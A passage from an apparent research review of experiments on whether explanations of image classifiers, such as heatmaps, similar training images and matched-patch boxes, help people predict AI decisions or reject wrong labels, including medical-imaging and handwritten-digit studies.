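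Yang and colleagues also selected their examples for helpfulness, whereas Shen and Huang used unselected heatmaps. This difference probably matters little, because the examples had no clear effect on errors and the heatmaps that did affect them were also unselected. Familiarity may matter more, since heatmaps in the 2021 experiment helped most with errors between classes that people knew well, such as barns and flagpoles. Shen and Huang didn't measure familiarity, but nearly half of their photos showed look-alikes. A person who can't tell two breeds of dog apart is unlikely to notice that a heatmap marks the wrong feature. Testing the same people on the heatmaps and photos with both sets of answer options would show how much each difference contributes.

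### Heatmaps of known faithfulness

A person might also misjudge a classifier because the heatmap is inaccurate. This is hard to test with photos, because people can rely on what they see in them and nobody knows exactly how accurate a given heatmap is. Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by using time series, shown as line charts, and a simulated AI whose rule they wrote themselves.

Each line was 200 points long and wandered at random. The researchers added a peak or valley 30 points wide somewhere along it. The AI put lines with an added peak in class A and lines with an added valley in class B. Similar bumps occurred all along the line by chance, so people needed the heatmap to find the added one. A fully faithful heatmap covered exactly those 30 points, apart from some noise to make it look realistic. For the other three versions, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways until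 it overlapped only 85%, 70% or 55% of the added peak or valley.

The 200 participants each saw one version. They made 20 practice predictions and learned the AI's answer after each, then made 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Faithfulness | Average correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
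| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive, because the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2.

Participants' scores were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully faithful heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted the AI in at least 80% of the test cases, while many others stayed close to 50%. With 70% or 55% faithfulness, nobody got more than 75% right. Less faithful heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

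Even a perfect heatmap showed only where to look. People had to work out for themselves that a peak meant A and a valley meant B, and many settled on something else, such as the overall trend of the line. Of the 23 people who predicted best in the fully faithful group, only 12 named the right pattern, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some may have learned to use the heatmap without being able to state the rule. In the 55% group, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole did little better than chance.

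It is unclear how far this applies to photos. A person who sees a misplaced heatmap on a picture of a dog can guess that it was meant to highlight the dog, so small inaccuracies might be harmless. But that guess is belief projection, and a person who makes it would fail to notice if the classifier had relied on the grass beside the dog. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether faithful heatmaps help people notice one. Every participant saw some heatmap, so it is also unclear whether the poor ones misled people or just didn't help.

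### Heatmaps drawn by simple rules

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tried to make heatmaps as easy to read as possible. Their 43 participants all had some experience with machine learning. In one task, participants had to choose which of two models was more likely to be right about a given photo. Both models were supposed to detect buses and trains, but Im and colleagues had trained one properly and the other on photos of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as buses and trains.

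Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps, the researchers made "oracle" heatmaps that followed simple rules. If a model predicted a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle, or an arbitrary rectangle if the photo had no vehicle. If it predicted neither, the map highlighted some other object. When the models agreed, the more confident model's map was brighter. Anyone who knew these rules could read the answer from the maps.

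Participants didn't know the rules, and few seem to have worked them out. They chose the better model 75.6% of the time with oracle maps on every photo and 67.8% with no maps, a difference that could be due to chance. With only about six people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It shows that people didn't find perfect heatmaps obvious, but not that the heatmaps are useless.

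Participants interpreted the same maps differently. One thought that a model looked for "long horizontal smears". Another thought that one model relied on smooth lines and the other on a mix of smooth lines and odd shapes. A third concluded that one model detected the main subject of the photo and the other detected things in the background. These are reasonable interpretations of the highlighted areas, but the shapes came from the researchers' rules, not from anything the models had computed.

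People disagree just as much about what ordinary heatmaps mean. With SmoothGrad, one participant took a large number of highlighted pixels to mean that the model was confused about what mattered. Another thought the model with more highlighted points was the safer choice for catching every bus and train. Nothing in the heatmap supports one interpretation over the other.

Heatmaps may also have distracted people from simpler evidence. In a second task, participants predicted whether a model would change its answer after the researchers blurred part of a photo. In the practice examples, a model that had found no bus or train never changed its answer. Five of the six people without heatmaps mentioned this pattern, but only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. But oracle maps made people more likely to mention that one model in the first task mistook cars for buses and trains.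 Five of 12 did so, compared with one of the six without maps.

### Leaky explanations

People also draw conclusions that an accurate explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 participants explanations of models simple enough for the explanations to be completely faithful. Participants most often drew unsupported conclusions from the kinds of explanation they understood best. Those who did so were overconfident, while those who recognised an explanation's limits were less confident.

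To find out how this happens, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. The interviews concerned credit decisions, not images. An AI had given an applicant called Alex a score of 31 for a higher credit card limit, and participants saw three explanations of that score:

- A list of contributions showed how much each fact about Alex had raised or lowered the score.
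- A counterfactual explanation gave the smallest set of changes that would produce a better score.
- A set of curves showed how the score would change if one fact changed and the rest stayed the same.

For each explanation, the interviewer asked four questions, such as which facts had mattered most and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation contained all four answers. Participants were generally right when the explanation contained the answer. When it didn't, they rarely noticed and answered by making up an assumption. Seven of the nine assumed that the facts in the smallest set of changes had mattered most to the original score. All nine judged importance from the shape of the curves. One said that the payment record "has the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". But a steep curve shows how the score would change if Alex's record changed,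 not how much the existing record contributed to the score of 31.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, after a term in software engineering for a simplification that works only if the user knows some of the details it hides. A person has to know how the software drew a curve to know what can be inferred from it. The explanation leaves this out, so people substitute their own theory. The interview format may have encouraged this, because people tend to offer an answer when asked a question. Nine people are also too few to show how common each assumption is.

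Heatmaps leave similar questions unanswered. A person who sees a heatmap highlighting a dog's ears might conclude that the classifier recognised the ears as a terrier's, that it would change its answer if the ears were hidden, or that it uses ears to identify every terrier. A heatmap of one photo supports none of these conclusions. Adding other explanations may not correct them. In the credit study, participants who saw all three explanations side by side often kept to the one they found most intuitive, even though the three together answered every question. One participant wrongly inferred each fact's importance from the curves, then found a similar ranking in the list of contributions and took this as proof that the curves could be read that way. Xuan and colleagues had more success with a chatbot that pointed out when a conclusion went beyond the explanation.

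## How explanations affect whether people accept a wrong label

Someone using an image classifier can already see its label, so they usually have to decide whether to believe it rather than predict it. They can go wrong by accepting a wrong label or by rejecting a right one. An explanation that makes every label look more believable leads people to reject fewer right labels but accept more wrong ones, so an experiment has to measure both mistakes.

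### Judging labels by their explanations alone

Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies, each with 50 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, on Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They hid the names of the labels, so participants could use only the photo and the explanation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in the agreement task, where participants judged one prediction, and 25% of the time in the distinction task, where they chose from four labels.

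| Method and photos | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Correct label picked from four (classifier right) | Correct label picked from four (classifier wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
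| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

On average, participants accepted 60% of the wrong labels and 71% of the right ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust predictions even when they are wrong. Participants could barely tell right labels from wrong ones, but the study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations caused the trust. With the labels hidden, people in such a group would have had no basis for an answer, but they might still have said "right" 60% of the time. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, people without any explanation expected the classifier to be right about most photos.

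The distinction task is less open to this objection. People picked the correct label about 40% of the time overall. They averaged 49% when the classifier was right but 29%, hardly better than chance, when it was wrong, which is when a user most needs help.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four labels the classifier had chosen. For misclassified birds with Grad-CAM maps, 53.6% of the answers were right, about twice the success rate for picking the correct species. So people could learn something from the maps about which label the classifier chose, but almost nothing about whether that label was correct. Telling people what the ImageNet photos showed didn't help either. Their success rate with Grad-CAM on correctly classified photos went from 51.2% to 49.2%, perhaps because they then favoured the map that most closely covered the named object.

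People's ratings of how closely parts of a photo resembled ProtoTree's prototypes also had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's own scores. Participants may therefore have seen no resemblance in a match that determined the model's choice of species. They had no trouble with decision trees themselves, scoring 86.5% on questions about a simple one.

People still valued the explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would choose it for identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for driving a car.

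### Adding an explanation to a label and a score

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay participants saw a photo, ResNet-34's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw no explanation. Each of the other groups also saw either a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map, a map of the photo's main object, or the three most similar training photos from the class ResNet-34 had chosen. About half of the participants judged ImageNet photos, and the rest judged dog breeds.

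All participants, including those who saw no explanations, read a short definition of the label and saw three typical photos of the class before every question. They had also practised on five photos with feedback. To help, an explanation therefore had to add something to this information, as it would in a well-designed product.

The table covers the unaltered photos, half of which the classifier labelled correctly. Accuracy is the share of decisions to accept or reject a label that were right.

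| Shown with the label | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels accepted | ImageNet: accuracy | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels accepted | Dogs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 73.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 73.9% | 77.9% | 60.5% | 58.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 79.0% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
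| Map of the main object | 83.8% | 39.6% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 53.8% | 58.9% |
| Three similar photos | 89.3% | 36.7% | 76.6% | 79.6% | 67.0% | 56.7% |

On ImageNet, the real heatmaps raised people's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The similar photos raised it by 3.4 points, and they were the only explanation that led people to accept clearly more right labels and clearly fewer wrong ones. In one case the classifier had called a bee-eater a lorikeet, but the lorikeets in the similar photos had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

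With dogs, the same kind of explanation raised the share of wrong labels people accepted from 58% to 67%. The three photos in each explanation all came from the breed the classifier had chosen. When that breed was nearly identical to the correct one, a lay person saw three dogs that seemed to match the mislabelled dog, and had no photos of other breeds to show that one of them would match better.

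Some of these false acceptances may have been reasonable. Nguyen and colleagues looked at the ImageNet photos with middling confidence scores that people shown similar photos had misjudged, and found that about 63% had debatable dataset labels. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), measured overreliance fell from 15.6% to 11.4% when the analysis left out 23 ambiguous medical images out of 50. But all of Nguyen and colleagues' groups judged the same pool of photos, so debatable labels don't easily explain differences between the groups.

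The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning experts on ImageNet photos, including some altered to fool the classifier. The six who were shown similar photos were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who were shown Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0%. Lay participants scored 76.1% and 72.6% on the same kind of mix. These results give no sign that knowing how Grad-CAM works is enough to make it useful, but 11 experts are too few to show that expertise makes people worse at reading heatmaps.

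### A heatmap made without the classifier

The most informative condition is the map of the main object, which Nguyen and colleagues made with PoolNet, a separate network trained to mark whatever stands out in a picture. PoolNet had no access to ResNet-34 or its label, so the map contained no information about why ResNet-34 had chosen "lorikeet". Even so, people who saw it did about as well as people who saw real heatmaps. On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant. On dogs, people did significantly better with the main-object map than with extremal perturbation.

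Whatever people got from the real heatmaps probably didn't come from the information about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often mark the main object whether the label is right or wrong, and when they do, a real map and a fake one look much the same. How well a map fitted the object was at most weakly correlated with people's accuracy (0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and negligible for the other combinations of method and dataset).

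The result doesn't extend to every kind of error. In Colin and colleagues' experiment with huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM helped but maps of eye-catching regions didn't, probably because those maps highlight the main object and the classifier relied on the background. A heatmap's connection with the classifier can help people only if the heatmap differs from what they would have looked at anyway.

The three kinds of map did affect people's willingness to accept a label. With dog images, people who saw the main-object map rejected the most labels, both right and wrong. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of these maps. People apparently took a poor map as a sign that the label was wrong, although the map had nothing to do with the label.

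### Accepting more labels without judging them better

The d′ index from the prediction experiments helps show whether an explanation makes people better at telling right labels from wrong ones or only more suspicious of labels in general. Calculated from the averages in the table, d′ for dogs is 0.47 with only the confidence score and 0.46 with the main-object map. People with the map were about as good at telling the labels apart as those without it, but more suspicious. For dogs, d′ falls to 0.39 with similar photos and to 0.35 with extremal perturbation. On ImageNet, similar photos raise it from 1.34 to 1.58.

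Average accuracy can almost completely hide a shift toward accepting labels. Showing similar photos changed accuracy on the dogs by less than 2 points, but people accepted 4 points more of the right labels and 9 points more of the wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a comparable result for different ways of presenting AI advice. Overall accuracy was similar, but people required less evidence when the design was built around a recommendation.

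*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the loss in people's decisions into two parts by comparing participants with two ideal decision-makers. Both ideals pick the best occasions to follow the AI, but one must follow it exactly as often as the participants did, while the other can choose how often. The gap between the two ideals is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The gap between the first ideal and the participants is the loss from following the AI on the wrong occasions.

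Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school entrance questions with AI help. Participants followed the AI too often, and the original researchers had suspected that this was why explanations brought no improvement. But by this calculation, most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and very little came from following it too often. If the same is true of images, telling people to be more sceptical would recover only a small part of the loss.

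### When accepting more labels makes sense

Half of the labels in the balanced test were wrong, but in ordinary use most are right. Someone who learns to trust a good classifier a little more should therefore make fewer mistakes overall, so it seems unfair to count that extra trust as a failure of the explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues' results for dogs depend heavily on the mix of photos. Over all the photos they tested, including altered ones, two thirds of the labels were wrong, and showing people similar photos significantly lowered their accuracy, from 61.7% to 57.2%. On the unaltered photos, where half the labels were wrong, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 56.7%. The researchers then estimated what would happen if easy and hard photos came up as often as they do in the full dataset. People shown similar photos would be right 82.9% of the time, the best result of all, against about 76%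 with the confidence score alone.

The break-even point follows from the acceptance rates, as it did for Yang and colleagues' explanations. Similar photos of dogs raised acceptance by 4.4 percentage points for right labels and 8.7 points for wrong ones, so the photos improve people's accuracy only if more than about 66% of the labels are right. ResNet-34 is right about 77% of the time on dogs, which is above the break-even point.

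The objection is strongest where the confidence score is already a good guide. Nguyen and colleagues called a photo easy if the classifier was right with a high score or wrong with a low one. Out of 1,000 dog photos in the natural mix, about 709 are easy with right labels and 32 are easy with wrong ones. Showing people similar photos raised the number of right labels they accepted from about 615 to 691, and the number of wrong ones from about 11 to 14. For almost any purpose, the benefit of accepting 76 more right labels far outweighs the harm of accepting three or four more wrong ones.

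This holds much less well for photos with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, where the classifier is unsure and a person's judgement could help most. For these photos, showing people similar photos raised their acceptance of right labels by 3 percentage points and of wrong labels by 8, and their accuracy fell from 52.4% to 50.0%, which is chance level. When the classifier was confident but wrong, with a score of at least 0.8, people accepted 74% of the wrong labels without an explanation, 81% with similar photos and 85% with extremal perturbation.

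Users can also accept more labels without any explanation. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the more often people follow an AI, the closer their joint accuracy comes to the AI's own. Accepting every dog label would be right about 77% of the time, slightly better than people did with the confidence score. A rule that accepts a label only if its score is at least 0.50 is right 81% of the time. People with similar photos did a little better than this rule, at 82.9%, but the comparison is rough because the estimates for people leave out some bands of confidence scores. People with heatmaps did worse than the rule.

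On ImageNet, where participants knew most of the objects, people were more accurate than the best threshold rule. The rule was right 80.8% of the time, people with the confidence score 84.8%, and people with heatmaps about 87% to 89%. Part of the gain with heatmaps came from accepting more of the easy correct labels. The gain is not evidence that people understood the classifier, because the 87% to 89% range includes people who saw the main-object map.

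Accuracy treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that d′ comes from, gives the best threshold for any pair of costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses it for people who check AI-assisted work. Leaving out any reward for right decisions, a person should reject a label when the evidence is at least β times as likely for a wrong label as for a right one, where

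β = (share right / share wrong) × (cost of rejecting a right label / cost of accepting a wrong one)

For the dog classifier, if both kinds of error are equally bad, β is 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, so a person should reject a label only on fairly strong evidence that it is wrong. If accepting a wrong label is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one, β drops to 0.33, and mild doubt is enough to reject the label. On this view, overreliance is "a criterion too lenient for the stakes". Accepting 67% of wrong labels could be tolerable in an app that identifies dogs in the park but reckless in a clinic.

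The classifier also has to be good compared with the person. In the model from *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people with a poor AI adviser do well only if they are generally sceptical of it and can also recognise the rare cases in which it is right and they are wrong.

### Evidence from medical images

Most recent work on whether explanations affect people's acceptance of wrong labels uses medical images, where accepting a wrong answer can seriously harm a patient. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, mostly heatmaps. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust or confidence, 24 found an increase. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers. Explanations helped in two of these, made things worse in two,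 had mixed results in one and had no effect in one. In both studies where explanations helped, they had been designed specifically to prevent uncritical acceptance.

In one of the more reliable studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. In another, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses. An explanation can neither help people who ignore the system nor cause them to over-rely on it.

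Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 student and qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. The participants then saw a heatmap, followed by the AI's answer and confidence, so the effects of the heatmap and the answer can be seen separately. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The table gives the participants' average accuracy at each stage.

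| | Before any AI feedback | After the heatmap | After the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the AI was right, the heatmap made no difference, and participants were swayed only by the verdict. When the AI was wrong, accuracy dropped somewhat after the heatmap, before participants saw the verdict, but this drop was not among the significant results. On examinations that showed an abnormality, accuracy fell significantly after the heatmap, from 65.9% to 57.6%. Participants' trust in AI also fell during the study, so people can become more wary of a system and still accept its errors. Rainey and colleagues had no group that looked at the X-rays twice without AI help, and many participants used their phones, so the heatmap may not be the only cause of the drops in accuracy.

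In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) found that heatmaps reduced the overreliance that written explanations had caused among 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays.

Registration software aligns a live X-ray with an earlier three-dimensional scan so that a surgeon can tell where the instruments are, and somebody might have to check that alignment during the operation. In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to judge whether the alignment was accurate to within 2 millimetres. Five people with engineering backgrounds then made the same judgement unaided, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus a Grad-CAM map and an indication of whether the AI was certain.

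The participants judged equal numbers of cases in which the AI had rightly accepted, rightly rejected, wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected an alignment. The researchers weighted the results by how often each type of case occurs. People were right 55% of the time unaided, 71% when they saw the AI's verdict, and 68% when they also saw explanations. The AI alone was right 76% of the time. People usually did well when the AI was right, but they often failed to overrule its mistakes.

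The 3-point difference between having explanations and not having them means very little. Each condition had 60 answers, or 15 for each type of case if they were evenly divided. Alignments that the AI rightly rejects make up 53.4% of the weighting, so a single answer about one of them moves the total by 3.6 points. Weighted accuracy is also a doubtful measure here, because about 72% of the alignments were bad, and a person who rejected every one without looking would have beaten all three groups. In this study, explanations modestly helped people overrule the AI on certain kinds of error, but not enough to make them consistently better than they were unaided. Participants nevertheless rated the version with explanations higher for trust and helpfulness.

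## Explaining an error with similar images or an altered image

Some explanations show a second picture to compare with the misclassified photo, rather than marking part of the photo. The second picture is either a similar training image or an altered copy of the photo. The reader then has to work out which of the many similarities or differences between the two pictures matter.

### How software finds similar images

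Before ResNet-50 computes its scores, it condenses a photo into 2,048 numbers called features. Software can run every training image through the same network, store the features, and look for the images whose features are most like those of a new photo. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, measure likeness by cosine distance:

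*D*(*Q*, *G*) = 1 − (*f*(*Q*) · *f*(*G*)) / (‖*f*(*Q*)‖ ‖*f*(*G*)‖)

where *Q* is the new photo, *G* is a training image and *f* gives an image's list of features. The top of the fraction multiplies matching features and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, each length being the square root of the sum of the squared features. With only two features, a photo with the values (3, 4) and a training image with (4, 3) have a distance of 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. An image with (6, 8) would be at distance 0 from the photo, because only the proportions count.

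A photo's nearest neighbours are the training images closest to it. Showing them suggests that the photo got its label because it resembles these images. This is literally true of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses the neighbours to decide the label. The one Nguyen and colleagues built picks the most common label among the 20 nearest, and labels 74.8% of ImageNet's validation photos correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50. An ordinary network does not compare the photo with its training images when it labels it. Software finds the neighbours afterwards, and they show which images the network represents in a similar way.

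Even when the neighbours shown did decide the label, the display can leave out a lot. Nguyen and colleagues show at most five neighbours, all from the predicted class. If 11 of the fox squirrel's 20 neighbours were sea lions and nine were fox squirrels, the reader would see five sea lions and a confidence of 55%, but none of the fox squirrels.

The display also doesn't show how the images are alike. The nearest-neighbour classifier labelled a photo of an ibex, a wild goat, "parachute", and the neighbours were parachutes against a similar cloudy blue sky. A reader can easily see that the background caused this error, because the pictures share almost nothing else. It is harder to tell which similarity mattered when a mislabelled kuvasz is shown with five Great Pyrenees, because the dogs look alike in almost every respect.

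### Wrong digits beside similar digits

Kenny, Ford, Keane and colleagues studied how neighbours affect people's judgement of errors. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, so participants could see for themselves that a label was wrong. The software worked out how much weight the network gave each feature, then used those weights to search for neighbours.

In the first experiment, by Kenny, Quinn and Keane, people judged 24 right labels and six wrong ones. People who saw neighbours rated the wrong labels as more correct than people who saw none did. The neighbours made no difference to ratings of right labels or to trust in the system. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two further experiments, which varied the share of errors. Participants rated how far they agreed that each label was correct, from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I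 agree strongly"). One group saw each digit with its three nearest neighbours and their labels. The other group saw three unrelated digits with labels, so that the screens looked alike. Every error was a near miss, such as a 6 labelled "0".

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 165 | 184 |
| Share of labels that were wrong | 3%, 30% or 60% | 4%, 12%, 20% or 28% |
| Average rating of wrong labels, with neighbours | 1.82 | 1.40 |
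| Average rating of wrong labels, without neighbours | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| Effect size (η²) | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The effect sizes mean the neighbours accounted for about 3% and 5% of the variation in ratings, after setting aside the effect of the error rate. The differences were roughly 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. Both differences were statistically significant, but all four average ratings of wrong labels were below 2, so people with neighbours still firmly disagreed with those labels. Ratings of right labels again barely differed (4.73 and 4.67 in Experiment 1).

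The share of errors had a larger effect. In Experiment 1, the average rating of wrong labels rose from 1.23 among people who saw 3% errors to 1.99 among those who saw 60%. This comparison is less reliable, because 3% of 30 digits is a single error, and the rating depends on which one it was. However, people trusted the system most when they saw the fewest errors, and showing them neighbours did not restore the trust lost through errors.

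### Misreading or ambiguity

A higher rating for a wrong label may not be a misreading, because some of these images are ambiguous. In Ford and colleagues' example, a 6 was labelled "0", and its neighbours were training images that also looked like 6s and were labelled "0". They suggest that people became more lenient because the network had worked consistently from badly labelled data. A reader who concludes this has understood the error well. But if participants reasoned this way, their ratings of how reasonable each label was would probably have risen too, and they didn't rise consistently. Ford and colleagues suspect, though, that people understood "reasonable" in different ways.

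People may also have learned something about the digit from the neighbours. The group with neighbours had read that people labelled the training images, so three similar shapes labelled "0" were some evidence that the writer meant a 0. Someone almost sure of a 6 should then become slightly less sure, and the rise of 0.2 points is about that small. Testing this would require independent readers' labels for each digit. Ratings should rise only for digits those readers disagree about if neighbours reveal ambiguity, but also for clear digits if neighbours make any label more believable.

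Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, looked at ambiguous photos more directly. They added boxes marking one important part of the photo and the best-matching part of a training image. The software searches the photo's 50 nearest neighbours for the region with the most similar features, skipping regions that mattered little to the neighbour's label. In a demonstration with a related method, the software traced the label "fence" on a photo of a zebra to the blue background and grass, which it matched to training photos of fences.

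In the experiment, 163 people rated 24 misclassified ImageNet photos, 12 with boxes and 12 with only the similar image. One photo showed a pot pie decorated with lemon, and the classifier had labelled it "lemon". The boxes marked lemon pulp in both the photo and the similar image. Someone who then rates "lemon" as more correct has correctly noticed lemon in the photo, and the fault lies mainly with a dataset that allows only one label per photo.

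The evidence that boxes had this effect is weak, however. The main difference Kenny and colleagues report, 1.93 against 1.77, is between two different sets of photos, both with boxes, and the first set got higher ratings in general. For the same photos with and without boxes, they report a rise from 2.83 to 3.04, but only for four ambiguous photos they picked after seeing the ratings. The p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. Every participant also saw a similar image, so the experiment can't show what similar images do on their own.

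### Numerals that people can't read

Showing that an image is ambiguous does little to excuse a classifier's error when the reader doesn't know the subject. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested 96 English speakers on familiar digits and on digits in Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka. Participants first saw an average image of each digit with its name. They then judged 21 labels in each script, nine of them wrong, and were always shown three neighbours (similar images). The researchers matched the two sets of images for how closely they resembled the typical digit.

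| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of right labels | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong labels | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Errors recognised as errors | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of neighbours for wrong labels | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds spent on each wrong label | 15.4 | 15.4 |

A rating of 1 or 2 counted as recognising an error, and the percentages appear to leave out neutral answers. People missed more than half of the Kannada errors, yet they spent no longer on them and found the neighbours about as helpful. The neighbours were unlikely to help them tell similar digits apart, because three examples of one Kannada digit show some of the ways to write it but not which small change would turn it into another. A reader of English already knows that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom and that closing the top would make it an 8.

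Ford and Keane conclude that explanations did not improve people's accuracy on unfamiliar errors, but their study can't establish this because nobody judged the digits without neighbours. The study does show that neighbours were not enough to make up for a lack of knowledge. This matters because the people most likely to want an explanation are often those who can't check the label themselves.

### Marking which parts match

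Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tried to make the comparison easier by linking corresponding parts of two images. Their classifiers take a photo's 50 nearest neighbours and divide every image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches. The classifiers then re-rank the neighbours by the five best-matching pairs of patches and return the most common label among the top 20.

The two versions find the pairs differently. CHM-Corr uses a separate network to find the counterpart of each patch, such as a beak for a beak, and then compares the features of the matched patches. EMD-Corr gives each patch a share of the image's importance and calculates the cheapest way to move the shares of one image onto the patches of the other:

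*d* = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between patch *i* of the photo and patch *j* of the neighbour, and *f*ᵢⱼ is the amount moved between them. The sum covers the five pairs with the largest flows.

The explanation shows up to five neighbours with boxes around the matched patches. Comparisons between these patches determine the ranking, so the boxes show what the classifier used. CHM-Corr labelled the ibex correctly because it matched mostly the animal and ignored the sky.

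In the experiments, 709 people accepted or rejected labels for ImageNet or bird photos. Half of the labels were wrong, and each condition had about 60 people. The acceptance rates in the table are calculated from each group's published accuracy and overall acceptance rate.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet: accuracy | Birds: accuracy | Birds: right labels accepted | Birds: wrong labels accepted |
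|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (ResNet-50) | 81.6% | 65.5% | 89.9% | 58.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.8% | 64.8% | 96.3% | 66.8% |
| CHM-Corr neighbours, boxes hidden | 77.6% | 65.7% | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| CHM-Corr neighbours, boxes shown | 77.2% | 69.7% | 86.0% | 46.6% |

The group without explanations did best on ImageNet, but the groups judged different classifiers on different photos, so this doesn't prove that explanations did harm. ResNet-50's errors may have been easier to spot. The last two rows make a fairer comparison because the classifier is the same. Showing the boxes made no clear difference on ImageNet but raised accuracy on birds by 4 points, a statistically significant gain.

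The boxes seem to have made people more suspicious of the labels without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The index of this ability, d′, calculated from the acceptance rates, is 1.17 both with and without the boxes. For EMD-Corr, it falls slightly, from 1.09 to 1.04. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that boxes on background or uninformative patches may lower people's confidence in the label. Acceptance fell by 14.7 points for wrong labels and 6.7 points for right ones, so the boxes raise people's accuracy when half of the labels are wrong, but not when fewer than about 31% are. CHM-Corr mislabels about 17% of the birds, so in ordinary use the boxes would probably lower accuracy.

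Plain neighbours had the opposite effect: people who saw them accepted wrong labels most often. In the 2021 experiment by two of the same researchers, people also found wrong labels more acceptable when they saw three similar dogs from the predicted breed. Neither experiment tested its examples for what readers would infer from them, as Bayesian teaching does.

The team accuracy in the paper's title is the accuracy when the classifier labels the images it is confident about and people judge its remaining labels. Teams using CHM-Corr were right 87.9% of the time on ImageNet and 86.3% on birds, compared with 85.4% and 85.5% for the classifier alone. Teams using ResNet-50 with no explanation were right more often, at 88.6% and 87.5%. On ImageNet, both teams gained 2.5 points over their classifiers, so the gain probably came from dividing the work. On birds, the gain was 0.8 points with CHM-Corr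 and 0.1 without an explanation.

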